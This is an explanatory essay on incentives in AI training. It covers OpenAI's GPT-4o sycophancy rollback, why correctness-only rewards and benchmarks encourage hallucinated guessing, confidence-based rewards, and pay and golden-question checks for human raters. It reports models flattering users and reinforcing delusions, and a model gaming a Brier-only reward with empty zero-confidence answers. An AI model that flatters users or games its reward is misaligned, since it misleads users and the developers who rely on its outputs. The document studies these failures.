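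OpenAI says the changes looked beneficial when it tested them individually. But its launch process had no test for sycophancy, so a single change could have made the model more sycophantic and still looked beneficial. Combining the changes may therefore have mattered less than the company suggests.

Some of the trouble seems to have started before the April update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that he and other leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. If these were signs of the same problem, restoring the previous version would not have removed it entirely.

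Research on other models suggests that the training after pretraining is at least partly responsible for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent before this later training and present in every version after it. The later training includes imitating example answers as well as training on preferences, so the result doesn't show that users' approval in particular is the cause.

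### OpenAI's promises and later models

In its May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, add sycophancy tests to the launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

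In its April post, OpenAI had promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses. That should help when bad advice has visible consequences, such as lost savings, but it may not help someone who never repairs a friendship and remains convinced that the chatbot was right.

Later models showed signs of improvement by 2026. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Outside researchers found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

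The size of any improvement can depend on how sycophancy is measured. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring it. Different measures can give different results. For example, Naveed and Fain's mildly and strongly sycophantic versions validated users equally often, but the strong version accepted their assumptions in 72% of answers, compared with 59% for the mild one. Even without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of two-choice questions, where 50% would be neutral. That test used a small model outside ChatGPT, so it doesn't contradict the reported improvement, but it shows that the tendency persisted in at least one newer OpenAI model.

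GPT-4o was also harder to withdraw because users liked it. Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the model, restored it for paying subscribers after complaints, and removed it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026.

Better training and the new sycophancy tests could have made OpenAI's models less sycophantic even if a tester's unease never delayed a launch, so the improvement is not evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise about qualitative objections. A clearer sign would be an update that OpenAI held back because testers disliked it, even though its metrics were good and no test for the fault existed yet.

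## Models rewarded only for correct answers

ChatGPT's users may have rewarded flattery partly because they couldn't tell good advice from bad when they voted. A verifiable reward based on an answer key avoids that problem, because it gives no credit for a pleasant tone. But a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model knew it or guessed it, and a model that admits ignorance usually scores the same as one that makes up an answer.

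### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, it scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better whenever it has any chance of being right. A model asked for a stranger's birthday would score higher on average by guessing a date, even though the guess has only about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

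Reinforcement learning strengthens the habit of guessing because no outcome favours abstaining. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question, saying "I don't know" in six and guessing in two. If one guess is right, training favours it over the other seven attempts, including all six abstentions. If both guesses are wrong, training favours none of the attempts.

A penalty for wrong answers can fix this. If a wrong answer loses k points, an answer with probability p of being correct scores p − (1 − p)k on average. This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives k = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

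| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores t and a wrong answer scores 0, we can subtract t from each score and divide by 1 − t. The scores become 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), as before.

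*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is above it. Otherwise, models that answer more readily will score best when the penalty is small, and models that abstain more often will score best when it is large.

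### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement by a model. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations persist after training because most of the main benchmarks reward guessing. They examined ten benchmarks that appear in influential leaderboards or model announcements. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer.

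The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge rate replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer, although Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the rubric without testing it.

They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough if the main benchmarks still reward guessing. A developer that chooses between versions of a model by benchmark score will tend to choose the one that guesses.

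OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table show the paper's figures with different penalties applied.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
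| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors as the newer model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would put the newer model ahead. Even the newer model is right on only 46% of the questions it answers, so with a penalty of 1 it would have scored higher by abstaining every time. These penalised scores are somewhat unfair to both models, because nobody had told them about a penalty.

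The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can leave out, but it is weak evidence that scoring causes hallucination, since the two models probably differ in many other ways. It also shows that a developer can resist pressure from leaderboards, because OpenAI released a model that declined half of these questions even though most of the main benchmarks gave no credit for declining.

### Other explanations for false answers

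Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination begins in pretraining, before anyone scores an answer, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed from the share of the sample that appears exactly once. Using this, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is *calibrated*, which here means roughly that its probabilities match how often statements occur in the text. Because the text usually states birthdays outright, the model does so too, even for people whose birthday it has never seen.

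*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, doesn't define truth separately from the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that wasn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, so this criticism applies mainly to the earlier theorem and doesn't affect the argument about scoring.

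Later training can also cause hallucination even when no answers are scored. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on new information at first reduced hallucination and then increased it.

Another objection is that right-or-wrong scoring explains why a model answers but not why it sounds certain. If the grader looks only at the date, "I'm not sure, but perhaps 7 March" gets the same score as "7 March". The confident tone may come from training on preferences instead, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers that began by expressing doubt.

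Training a model to reason doesn't always make it guess more. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two of its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined to answer more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. OpenAI suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise what it doesn't know, but the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI had also rewarded abstention.

A survey of benchmarks can't settle these questions, because a benchmark score isn't necessarily the reward used in training. Experiments that control the reward provide more direct evidence.

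### Fewer refusals after mathematics training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the same models before and after training, which METR could not do with finished coding agents. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so the reward for this reply was always 0.

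The researchers then tested the models on questions that can't be answered, such as a word problem with a key number missing. After training, all four models declined to answer less often on all three test sets, and nine of the twelve refusal rates were 2% or lower. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one set before training and 8% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with ones meant to be unanswerable, and rewarded the model for responding "I don't know" to those. OpenAI's o3-mini created them by altering ordinary problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% unanswerable, so roughly one in eight rewarded the model for refusing an answerable problem.

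The table compares ordinary training with the mixed training. The accuracy column is a simple average over five mathematics tests.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, answerable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |
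| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |

Training models to refuse unanswerable questions lowered their average accuracy by two to four points. The largest losses, of seven to ten points, were on a test with only 40 problems. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

The new reward still gave "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer on answerable problems, so it mainly taught the models to spot faulty questions. It can also encourage them to refuse answerable ones. Suppose a share u of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which. Refusing earns an average reward of u, while answering earns (1 − u)p, where p is the chance of solving an answerable problem. If u is 10%, refusing earns more only when p is below about 11%. If u is 50%, refusing earns at least as much as answering, whatever the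 value of p.

The models could only partly tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, which may help explain why accuracy fell when half the training problems were unanswerable. It dropped from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model. These models also had only half as many solvable problems to learn from.

Shi and colleagues think the refusals on factual questions show that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their tests can't establish this, because all five accuracy tests were in mathematics, and a model that refused every factual question, including easy ones, would have scored 100% on the refusal test. If the training made models too reluctant to answer factual questions, the added reward may have replaced one kind of neglect with another that nobody measured.

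### A reward for honest confidence

A developer can instead have the model answer every question and say how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, a measure of how far a forecaster's stated probabilities are from what happened. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

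c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing.

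The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, the honest answer would score −0.24 and the deliberately wrong one 0. When the researchers trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. A logarithmic penalty, another common choice, can outweigh the reward for correctness because it has no upper limit. In a simple prediction task, it led a model to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, although this didn't happen on a more realistic set of questions.

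For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. A control model earned a reward only for correct answers. The researchers repeated the comparison with mathematics problems.

*Calibration error* here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence. An error of 0.20 means stated confidence was off by 20 percentage points on average.

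| Training and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with confidence reward | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, with confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other tests | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of question | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other tests | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

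The HotpotQA control model was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and 46% of other questions. These error rates match its calibration errors because its stated confidence was close to 100% on nearly every answer.

Most of this overconfidence was present before the model was trained on correctness, however. The calibration error was already 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 on the six other tests. Training reduced the error on HotpotQA, mainly because more of the confident answers were now right, and raised it slightly on the other tests. This model was poorly calibrated from the start, whereas the models in Shi and colleagues' experiment stopped refusing questions they had previously refused. The economic model also distinguishes these two cases. Weakening the reward for correctness might have preserved some refusals, but it wouldn't have taught the overconfident model to estimate its confidence.

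Confidence is unusually easy to score. The answer key already shows whether each answer is right, so the developer needs only the model's stated confidence and a simple calculation. Scoring the readability of code, by contrast, requires a person to read it. Adding a confidence term to the reward improves what Baker called congruity without requiring any new human judgement.

### The cost of the added reward

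The confidence reward reduced accuracy very little on the kinds of question used in training. The drop of 0.9 points on HotpotQA could easily be due to chance, since the test had only 1,000 questions. On other subjects, accuracy rose by 2.3 points after HotpotQA training and fell by 1.6 points after mathematics training.

The clearest drawback was that answers to HotpotQA questions grew from an average of 92 tokens to 249, mostly because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. When the researchers instructed the trained model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens, with an accuracy of 61.7% and a calibration error of 0.09. A developer could therefore keep most of the benefit with few extra tokens.

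Before the mathematics training, one variant was trained on 500 examples that included a stronger model's analyses of uncertainty. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. The model often found the right answer while reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%. The confidence reward probably didn't cause the drop, since the model trained without the examples had no comparable one.

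The benefit may also vary between models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the confidence reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. The reward also doesn't train a model to abstain, because even an answer that is unlikely to be correct has a positive expected reward. A developer could hide every answer with a stated confidence below 75%, but this would be unreliable on unfamiliar subjects, where calibration errors were still above 0.20 for the models in the table.

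Damani and colleagues also tried giving half a point for "I don't know", which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Accuracy on HotpotQA was again 62.1%, but when they told the model to answer everything and state its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. This reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. The researchers also suspect that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop trying to solve them and so never learn how. If so, penalties that work well in an exam could slow learning in training.

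A developer could also leave the original reward alone and train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's suggestion to give two tasks to different workers. The best such predictor had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, not much worse than the confidence reward. However, this approach requires running two large models instead of one.

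### Instructions the answer key ignores

Answer keys also don't measure whether a model followed instructions about the form of its answer. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Fu, Gu and colleagues wrote 420 mathematics problems with added instructions, such as to use fewer than 500 words or no commas. A short program can check each instruction. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on 51% of the problems. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave instructions about the reasoning itself, and none of the open models it tested complied more than a quarter of the time.

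Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen models in several ways to test whether training was responsible. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose instruction following fell most.

| Training | Followed all instructions | Accuracy on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Reward for correct answers | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| The same, with a small reward for layout | 14.5% | 24.8% |
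| Imitation of a stronger model's reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reward for correct answers | 7.6% | 32.8% |

The reward for correct answers doubled this model's accuracy, but the model followed all the instructions on 23 fewer of the 420 problems. The other three models also got worse at following instructions, but only by two, four and eight problems, which could be chance. None of the four was good at it to begin with.

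In three of the four models, imitation reduced instruction following more than the correctness reward did, even though imitation doesn't score the model's attempts. The examples the model imitated all ended in a correct answer, so correctness still influenced what it learned. But the result suggests that multitask distortion from the reward isn't the whole explanation.

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instructions and the final answer. When they repeated the instructions at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the model followed all of them on 59% of problems instead of 44%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70% to 64%. They also continued training a smaller model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed all the instructions on 19% of problems and scored 29% on mathematics tests, compared with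 14% and 40% with a limit of about 8,000.

The small reward for layout gave 0.1 points for using markers that separate the reasoning from the answer. It restored most of Qwen2.5-7B's instruction following but lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, and it made little difference to the two models specialised in mathematics. Fu and colleagues did not try rewarding the model directly for following instructions, although they already had programs to check whether it did. If that reward worked even when the model reasoned at length, the distance between instructions and answer would be a less serious obstacle than they suspect.

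## Pay and quality checks for human raters

Developers still depend on paid raters to judge chat model replies that neither an answer key nor a program can judge. An employer can measure a rater's speed, her agreement with other raters, and her performance on *golden questions*, which are items with known answers placed among her ordinary tasks. It can't easily see whether she checked a claim before accepting it, or whether she reported her own opinion when she expected others to disagree. Checking takes time and honest dissent lowers her agreement rate, so both can make her look worse on the employer's measures.

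### Time limits in rating work

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a September 2025 *Guardian* investigation by Varsha Bansal. Bansal spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company whose staff rate the output of Google's Gemini models. One rater started with 30 minutes per task. Six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each. If a task contains two such answers and she reads 250 words a minute, reading takes four minutes, so her time for fact-checking and rating fell from 26 minutes to 11.

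Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, says that managers first told her to put quality before quantity. They soon asked why a task had taken her an hour, and after two months a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Google also stopped letting Gemini raters skip questions outside their expertise, so they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

Google replied that the ratings are one of many sources of data on how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models." GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google's description is complete, rushed ratings would mislead the people who evaluate its models, but the models would not learn from them directly. The Nation (2025) gives an estimate of up to 12,000 AI contract workers for Google.

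Raters have complained about time before. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that workers on Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had only three minutes to respond. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA, a union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. More than half of the workers who get an estimated time for each task said it is often too short to do the task accurately. The survey also found that 87% regularly get tasks they lack the training for. A union has an interest in publicising complaints, but these match what the GlobalLogic raters said.

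Some pay rules even penalise care. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor for a leading AI lab says that the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and that she got no pay for tasks that ran over. Under this rule, a rater who looks up a doubtful claim near the end of her time can lose all her pay for the task.

Checking other people's work can also pay less than producing it. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for the platform Outlier. Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If the model solved one of his own problems quickly, he was paid nothing for it.

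Insecure work gives raters another reason to favour quantity. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya, a writer who had to install monitoring software for a project run by Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and Mercor later cancelled it. When Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, evaluating chatbot conversations, she worked until she had to sleep. Unpaid hours add to the pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South were unpaid for about a third of their working time.

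Most of these accounts come from a few workers, many of them anonymous, and they may not be typical. They show that some employers reward speed, but nobody in these reports measured how accurate the ratings were.

### What golden questions reveal

Two papers with several authors in common apply the principal-agent model to human raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater by a single number, η, the share of comparisons she treats carefully. She answers those as a randomly chosen careful person would and flips a coin for the rest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) allows for other descriptions of carelessness, but the coin-flipping rater is one of its main examples.

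The company can't observe η, so it checks n of her answers, estimates her quality and pays her accordingly. A common rule is a base wage plus a bonus if she passes the check. The rater knows the rule and, like Holmström and Milgrom's agent, weighs her pay against the burden of her effort, which rises faster as her quality approaches perfection. The company wants to maximize the value of good data minus her pay.

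For example, a careful rater (η = 1) gets a clear golden question right 95% of the time. A careless rater who reads half of the comparisons and flips a coin for the rest gets it right 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5% of the time. The last column below shows roughly how many checks the company needs to tell the two apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Check | Careful rater | Careless rater | Checks needed |
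|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions with clear answers | 95% right | 72.5% right | 25 |
| Her own answers when a comparison appears twice | 90% the same | 70% the same | 40 |
| Majority view on close calls, if the company knows it | 70% agreement | 60% agreement | 240 |
| One expert's view on close calls | 58% agreement | 54% agreement | 1,700 |

With 20 golden questions and a pass mark of 17, the careful rater passes 98% of the time and the careless one 16%. With five questions and a pass mark of four, the careful rater still passes 98% of the time, but the careless one's pass rate rises to 58%.

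The last two rows assume that 70% of careful readers prefer the same answer. The expert may belong to the other 30%, so even two careful people agree only 58% of the time. This is the main reason Liu and colleagues doubt the usual practice of having an expert inspect a rater's work. They calculated how many checks an inspector would need for four real sets of preference data, assuming the inspector knew the exact share of people who would prefer each answer. For three of the sets, the inspector would need 100 to 500 checks to bring the chance of a mistake down to a reasonable level. If a rater does 1,000 comparisons a week, a company that reviewed her weekly would have to redo a large part of her work.

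They propose showing the rater some comparisons twice instead of having an expert inspect her work. This takes no expert time, and it doesn't penalise unusual tastes, because the rater only has to agree with herself. In their calculations, it outperformed expert inspection over a wide range of sample sizes, even when careful raters sometimes changed their minds.

These results depend on the assumption that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will agree with herself every time, while the careful rater in the table does so only 90% of the time. A bonus for consistency would therefore catch people who click at random but reward those who rate by a simple rule, such as length or tone.

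Liu and colleagues recommend golden questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They find candidates by choosing the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that human experts then remove the bad ones. For most of the six datasets, the model they tested matched people's choices more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

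But a rater can get questions with obvious answers right by skimming. Suppose a skimmer gets 92% of the obvious comparisons right and 55% of the subtle ones, while a careful rater gets 95% and 80%. With 20 obvious golden questions and a pass mark of 17, the skimmer passes 93% of the time, though she does little better than chance on subtle comparisons. If a reward model is used to choose the golden questions and is confidently biased towards long answers, some questions will have the wrong answer on file, and a careful rater will be marked wrong on them.

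Raters may also hand the comparisons to a chatbot. The chatbot would probably answer most of these golden questions correctly, since another model found them easy, and might answer quite consistently when a comparison appears twice. Monitoring software could catch some of these raters, but their scores alone would not distinguish them from careful readers.

Liu and colleagues tested their golden questions on 90 people from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies. They compared them with a standard survey check, a question that tells the participant to choose a particular option. People who answered all the checks correctly were more accurate on the other comparisons than people who missed one, and the gap was wider with the golden questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the golden questions influenced behaviour more, but it shows more directly that they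 are better at identifying accurate raters. Testing whether they make anyone more careful would require comparing people who know they face golden questions with people who face none.

### Why extra checks help slowly

In the example above, both raters had fixed habits, so we could quickly tell them apart with more checks. But a rater who knows the pass mark can adjust her effort to it.

With 20 golden questions and a pass mark of 85%, a rater who reads everything carefully earns the bonus 98% of the time. If she reads only 85% of the comparisons carefully, her chance falls to 80%. With 1,000 golden questions and the same pass mark, she would earn the bonus more than 99% of the time either way, so the bonus wouldn't deter her from neglecting 15% of her work. The company could raise the pass mark, but careful readers get some questions wrong too. A pass mark near their true accuracy would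 deny some of them the bonus through bad luck, and raters who dislike risk would want higher pay to accept that.

Both papers prove that this makes the benefit of checking grow considerably more slowly. With a pass-or-fail bonus, the gap between the company's result and the result it could get by observing quality directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Liu and colleagues also show that if pay rises steadily with the score, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Going from 25 checks to 100 would reduce the gap to about 42% of its original size with a pass-or-fail bonus and to 25% with pay that rises steadily. These percentages are rough, because the formulas describe large numbers of checks.

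Steady pay works better because, as with Holmström's constant commission, one more correct answer always earns her something.

The quality of each check also matters. In the example, if the company wants raters to read 90% of comparisons carefully, one clear golden question provides about 90 times as much information about their effort as one expert's view of a close call. Under steady pay, the company would need about 90 times as many expert checks as golden questions to get the same result.

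These models treat effort as a single quantity, so a rater who works harder does so on every comparison. The models therefore can't show what happens when she works hard on whatever the checks measure and less hard on the rest. She can do this if the golden questions cover only obvious cases or if she can recognise them, but not if they look like ordinary work and cover its full range of difficulty, because then any comparison might be a check. Liu and colleagues warn that too few golden questions leave the system open to attack by raters, and suggest using between a few tens and a hundred.

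### Experiments on pay and quality

Researchers have mainly used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, to test how pay affects online workers. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2009 finding by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts that higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do each one better. The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that Watts used data from an online experiment to question the common belief that high pay ensures high-quality work.

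Ho and colleagues also describe a study by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) that compared fourteen incentive schemes. Four of the schemes tied pay to quality, and the quality of work differed little between them. However, the bonuses were only 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents.

Ho and colleagues ran larger experiments to find out when a quality bonus helps. In one, workers earned 50 cents for proofreading an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. The researchers offered bonuses of the same size for three other tasks.

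| Task | Effect of a $1 quality bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1.3 more mistakes found | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes per minute |
| Spotting differences between pictures | More correct answers | Yes, 0.17 more correct pairs per minute |
| Copying handwriting | No clear effect | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | No clear effect | No |

The bonus helped only on tasks where workers who took longer did better work. Workers copying handwriting already got 95% of the words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Those transcribing speech got only 75% right, but trying harder apparently didn't help them understand the accent. People who took longer may have differed in other ways, so the last column doesn't prove that the extra time improved their work. Ho and colleagues suggest that an employer run a small trial at a fixed wage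 to see whether slower workers do better before paying for quality.

By this test, a bonus should help with parts of a rater's job such as looking up a date or running a program, which take time and usually improve the verdict. Deciding which of two poems is more moving may not get more reliable after the first few minutes. Some fact-checking is like the accented speech, because a rater with no medical training can't judge an answer about chemotherapy however hard they try.

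The size of the bonus also mattered. A 5-cent bonus made little or no difference to proofreading, and overall each extra dollar went with about 1.4 more mistakes found. The pass mark mattered less. Marks of 25% and 75% gave similar results, though the evidence for 25% was weaker, and a mark of 100% didn't clearly help. But workers who had to find five mistakes did much worse than workers who had to find 25% of what others found, even though 25% of the total of 20 is also five. The second group didn't know the total, and may have worked harder because they couldn't tell when they had done enough. A company might get a similar benefit by not telling raters how many golden questions they can miss.

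Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more mistakes than those on the basic 50 cents. That was as many as workers offered the quality bonus found, although the bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it. This seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues' explanation is that workers on the site always fear that an employer will reject poor work and refuse to pay. When they told workers that finding a single mistake was enough to get paid, those on basic pay found 1.5 fewer mistakes.

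They add this fear to the usual model of effort. A worker chooses quality q to maximise

p·P(base | q) + b·P(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, the two probabilities are her own beliefs and c(q) is the cost of producing that quality. If she thinks careful work raises her chance of payment from 80% to 95%, care is worth 7.5 cents to her when the base payment is 50 cents and 22.5 cents when it is $1.50. If it costs her 10 cents' worth of effort, she will be careful only at the higher wage. In the earlier studies, workers found the tasks easy or had clear instructions, so they may have had little doubt about getting paid.

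This matters for the better-paid experts who now do much of this work. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that pay at Mercor averages $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers generally, by the company's own figures. The higher rate probably attracts more knowledgeable people, and it gives them more to lose. But they will be careful about whatever they think the company notices. If they think it mostly notices slow work, the fear of losing a good job could make them hurry.

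Ho and colleagues counted only the real mistakes people found or the correct answers they gave. Their results therefore show that people respond to a reward for measurable quality, but not whether those people neglected anything else, as the factory workers in Fujian did.

### Paying for agreement

When no answer key exists, a company can compare raters with one another. This works fairly well if each rater's own judgment is the best predictor of what the others will say. Suppose raters compare two answers, each equally likely to be the better one, and careful raters pick the better one 80% of the time. Two careful raters then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A rater who has read the answers does best by reporting what she thinks, since the opposite choice would match a colleague only 32% of the time.

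The incentive reverses when a rater can tell that she is in the minority. In the earlier example of a short, accurate answer and a longer one with a mistake, a quarter of raters checked the facts and chose the short one. If the company pays 20 cents for matching another rater, an honest vote for the short answer earns 5 cents on average and a vote for the longer one earns 15. This payment gives a rater who understands it a reason to guess which answer will look better to people in a hurry, and no reason to check the facts.

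Of Shaw, Horton and Chen's four schemes based on quality, only the one that punished workers for disagreeing with others clearly produced better work than ordinary pay. So pressure to agree can improve work on average, but that is little evidence of its effect on the occasional comparison where the majority is wrong.

GlobalLogic's raters had to settle disagreements in "consensus meetings". One rater told the *Guardian* that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answer. Casilli, a sociologist quoted in the article, says that such collaboration can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result. After such a meeting, the company's records would show that the two raters agreed, but not that one of them had noticed a problem.

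*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that also compare raters' reports but try to pay more for honesty than for guessing the majority view. One version, by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, rewards a rater for matching a colleague on the same comparison and subtracts how often their reports would match on different comparisons. The subtraction removes agreement unrelated to the answers being compared. Each row of the table assumes that all raters follow the same strategy and that the better answer and the longer answer each appear first in half of the comparisons.

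| Strategy | Matches on the same comparison | Matches on different comparisons | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

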